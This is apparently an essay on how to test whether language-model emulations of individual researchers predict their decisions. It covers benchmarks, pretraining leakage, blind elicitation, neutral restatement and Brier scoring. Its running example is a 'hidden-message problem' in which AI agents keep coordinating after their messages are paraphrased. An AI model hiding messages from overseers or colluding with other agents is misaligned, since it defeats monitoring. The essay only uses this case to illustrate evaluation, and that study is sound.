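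Three senior academics assessed the bots' work. Every surviving report on reviewing and supervision judged that it met the required standard, and no overall assessment placed either bot below Senior Lecturer in the Australian system. These assessments graded quality, so a bot could do well with advice that the scholar would never give. The assessors described one bot as better at policing concepts and the other as better at turning ideas into research designs, which fits the scholars they were built from. That suggests the bots weren't interchangeable, but we would expect mimicry to produce recognisable habits too.

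Deng and Liu argue that institutions may not care about the difference, because a bot only has to be good enough to do the job. That may be true of a first review of a manuscript, but such a bot doesn't help a colleague who wants to know what this particular researcher would do with an unfamiliar problem.

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* addresses unfamiliar problems more directly. Its benchmark covers 217 AI researchers and reserves each one's most recent topic for testing. A model has to produce the reasoning behind a paper on that topic, from background and motivation to approach and solution. A GPT-5-nano judge then gives five marks out of 5 for consistency with different aspects of the researcher's thinking. The main results use 100 of the researchers. Averaging the five marks gives:

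| Model | No history | Another researcher's history | Own earlier topics | Own papers on the new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.09 | 2.88 | 3.12 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.52 | 3.36 | 3.56 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.81 | 3.63 | 3.81 | 4.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.18 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.40 |

A researcher's own earlier work raised the average by at most 0.05 points compared with no history. Models did better with the right person's history than with someone else's, but mostly because the wrong history made them do worse. The paper emphasises this gap and treats it as evidence that models can imitate individual behaviour. The larger gains came from papers on the new topic, which an emulation won't have if the person has never worked on that topic.

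Three senior PhD students also rated the outputs. When GPT-5.1 had only a researcher's earlier topics, the students judged that it successfully transferred the researcher's way of thinking in 2% of cases and simply imitated past work in 51%. The students agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.43), and they weren't the researchers being emulated. Even so, the judge's average score of 4.22 out of 5 looks very generous next to a 2% rate of successful transfer.

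After joint training on many researchers, Qwen3's outputs shared more words with the researchers' real texts (ROUGE-1 rose from 23.1 to 27.2), but the judge's average score fell from 3.52 to 2.87. This should worry anyone tuning an anchor, because a developer who tracked only word overlap would have seen an improvement. Both measures are automatic, so the results don't establish that decision fidelity fell.

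*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) prompts a model to impersonate each of 535 physicists and philosophers of science who had taken a survey. It compares the views of the human respondents as a group with those of the emulations as a group, so it doesn't test any single emulation.

### Freezing the record at a date

A date split provides a substitute for the missing choice. As with questions built from a corpus, the emulation uses only material from before a cut-off date. The test decisions should preferably come from a topic she took up later, so that the topic is new to the emulation but her choice is on record.

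*MirrorMind* used a split of this kind for 200 scientists. The emulation received only publications from before the cut-off and picked the scientist's next paper from ten candidates. With GPT-4o-mini, it was right 52.4% of the time, versus 42.1% for the same model without the memory system. With Qwen3-14B, the figures were 49.3% and 37.4%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so most of the gain over guessing didn't depend on the memory system. The question included the scientist's recent papers, and scientists often write their next paper on a similar topic.

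A split also tests only problems she went on to work on. There is little record of the problems she considered and turned down, although turning them down may have shown her judgement better.

#### Leakage from pretraining

The underlying model may have been trained on her later papers even if they are removed from the anchor. A later paper in which she paraphrases agents' messages could reveal her choice even if it doesn't discuss the decision itself.

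Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, study this problem in forecasting. Let *Y* be 1 if an event happened and 0 if it didn't, and let *P* be the probability the model gave it. The Brier loss is (*P* − *Y*)², so lower is better. They assume that leaked information pulls the model's honest forecast *P*₀ towards the outcome:

*P* = (1 − *w*)*P*₀ + *wY*

Here *w* is the share of the leaked signal that the model uses, and the loss becomes (1 − *w*)²(*P*₀ − *Y*)². Suppose that without the leaked signal the emulation would give a 40% chance that the researcher drops a project, and she did drop it. Its loss would be 0.36. If *w* is 0.5, its forecast rises to 70% and the loss falls to 0.09. Using half of the leaked signal removes three quarters of the loss and changes the emulation's most likely answer from wrong to right.

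A leak improves a forecast most when the forecast would otherwise have been furthest from the outcome, so leakage probably inflates an emulation's results most on atypical items. Leakage is also worse for well-documented events, so a famous researcher is harder to test than an obscure one.

A common check for leakage compares a model's results before and after its training cut-off. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models using only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because models know more about the period close to their cut-off. An auditor would normally interpret that difference as leakage. Finding no difference doesn't rule out leakage either, because the effects of leakage and recency can offset each other.

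The paper proposes comparing the main model with an older one whose cut-off comes before all the decisions being tested. Suppose the main model matches the researcher on 58% of decisions from before its own cut-off and 48% of later ones, while the older model matches her on 46% of the earlier decisions and 42% of the later ones. The main model does ten points better on the earlier decisions and the older model does four points better, so the estimated leakage is six points. This assumes that recency affects both models equally. With 40 decisions in each period, the estimate could also have a standard error of up to about 16 points, so the method is more useful for a developer who pools the emulations of many people.

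Instructing a model to forget what happened after a date doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent, and that date filters on retrieval let later material through. A developer could instead train a model only on text from before the date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes several such efforts, including models with yearly cut-offs from 2000 to 2024, but one historical model with 13 billion parameters still leaked later knowledge. Models trained this way are also much weaker than the ones a developer would want to use for research advice.

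The simplest test for a single researcher uses decisions she made after the model's training cut-off and hasn't published. Each time the developer switches to a newer model, some of those decisions are no longer safe to test on.

### Getting the person's answer first

If the researcher is available, the developer can ask her about a problem she has never worked on. In blind elicitation, she writes down her choice and reasons before seeing the emulation's answer, as Dennett did.

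The order matters because agreeing with an answer is much easier than producing it. The emulation's answer may include an option that wouldn't have occurred to her, and reading it in her own turns of phrase could make it feel like something she was about to say. She might also accept a vague answer by filling the gaps with her own views. BMJ's *Is that what I think like?* (2025) describes how the builder of a chatbot representing the philosopher Peter Singer tested it with Singer and colleagues and revised it repeatedly. This is a sensible way to catch misstatements of someone's position, but a philosopher's approval of an answer he has read doesn't show that he would have given it.

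A developer can measure how much the emulation's text sways people. Each participant answers some new problems unaided, some after reading the emulation's recommendation, and some after reading an equally fluent argument, in the same voice, for the option it rejected. If people chose the emulation's option 60% of the time unaided, 80% after reading its recommendation and 45% after reading the opposite argument, their endorsements would depend heavily on what they had just read. Adding a version with the same arguments in plain wording would separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the arguments.

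Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% takes about 80 problems in each group, which is too many for one busy researcher. Several emulated researchers could share the work. A developer emulating only one researcher should collect that researcher's answers before she sees the model's, and should not count it as a match if she only endorses the model's answer afterwards.

### Removing the style before comparing

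Suppose the researcher's blind answer to the hidden-message problem was:

> Paraphrase everything first. If they still coordinate, it's probably shared habits from training, and I'd leave it there.

Neutral restatement puts both answers into the same plain form before anyone compares them:

| | Emulation | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Paraphrase every message | Paraphrase every message |
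| If coordination continues | Keep investigating | Stop |
| Reason | The code must be somewhere else | Shared training explains the coordination |

The answers agree on the first step but not on what to do next. A test limited to the first experiment would count this as a match, and a reader of the original answers could easily overlook the difference. On a new problem, reasons and stopping conditions should get separate marks because they help predict her next decision.

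Someone who doesn't know which answers are whose should restate them, and a second person should check that every condition is still there. A language model can write the first draft, but it may tidy up a bad argument or drop an "unless". It also helps to run the in-character classifier on the restated answers. If it can still distinguish the researcher's from the emulation's, either some of the style remains or the reasons differ, and a person has to read the answers to find out which.

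Restating answers is also worthwhile when a model compares them. Style easily sways judges, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can identify a text's author from a single sample. As a similar precaution, *MirrorMind* presented its candidate papers as summaries written by a language model.

Restated answers still have to be compared with the researcher's own answer. If she hasn't given one, her colleagues can guess which option she would choose. The risk, as with the Dennett experts, is that their guesses will reflect what she used to think.

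### When the person has no settled answer

All of these methods assume that there is a right answer to what the researcher would choose. On a problem she has never considered, there may not be one until somebody asks her, and her answer could then depend on the wording of the question or the first example that comes to mind. She may also change her mind the next day. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that Dennett later wanted to amend one of his ten answers.

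It may be unclear which version of the person the answers should be judged against. Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot, or an average, of someone's output over time. A reader of his post suggested giving recent writings more weight, which might have prevented the answer about robots. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that relying heavily on a small set of texts can produce strange or unstable results. A developer who limits retrieval to the person's last two years of writing faces the same trade-off.

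BMJ's *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (2025) asks what to conclude if Singer's chatbot takes a more cautious position than Singer does and his published work supports the chatbot. The post questions the assumption that the philosopher has the last word, since he is also interpreting his earlier views. That is a fair point if the aim is to work out which position follows from his books. But an emulation meant to predict a person's decisions is wrong if the person decides otherwise, however well it argues from the books. The developer has to choose between these aims before seeing the results.

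Even with that settled, the researcher's choice could mean her first answer, her considered answer or a distribution of possible answers.

The person's first answer is the one she chooses after a fixed time with fixed material. It is easy to collect, and the developer can score exact matches against the retest ceiling. However, scoring against first answers rewards an emulation for reproducing her hasty mistakes. This method suits an emulation that stands in for her in quick conversations.

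The person's considered answer is what she chooses after thinking for a day and fairly considering the main objections. It is a better target for decisions that will take months of work. The emulation should get the same objections and time to reason, but she shouldn't see its arguments, or the comparison is no longer blind. The order of the objections could affect her choice. If she changes her mind in a second round with the objections reordered, the problem has no stable considered answer, and the developer shouldn't score the emulation's answer as right or wrong.

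A distribution of answers allows for choices that could go either way. Suppose she would continue a project with probability *q*, and the emulation gives that option probability *e*. The emulation's expected Brier loss is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*e* − *q*)²

This is lowest when *e* equals *q*, so the emulation does best by reporting her true uncertainty. For *q* = 0.6, three emulations would score as follows:

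| Emulation | Expected matches | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "continue", with certainty | 60% | 0.40 |
| Says "continue" with 60% probability | 60% | 0.24 |
| Picks at random as often as she would, with certainty each time | 52% | 0.48 |

Counting matches can't distinguish the first two emulations, although only one of them represents her uncertainty. It also penalises the emulation that varies its answers exactly as she does.

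The developer can estimate the average loss from one blind answer to each of many problems, but can't estimate *q* for any single problem this way. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect emulation would lose an average of 0.25 on problems where she is equally likely to choose either option. The developer should therefore compare the emulation's loss with that of a simple forecast that gives each option a probability equal to the share of her peers who chose it.
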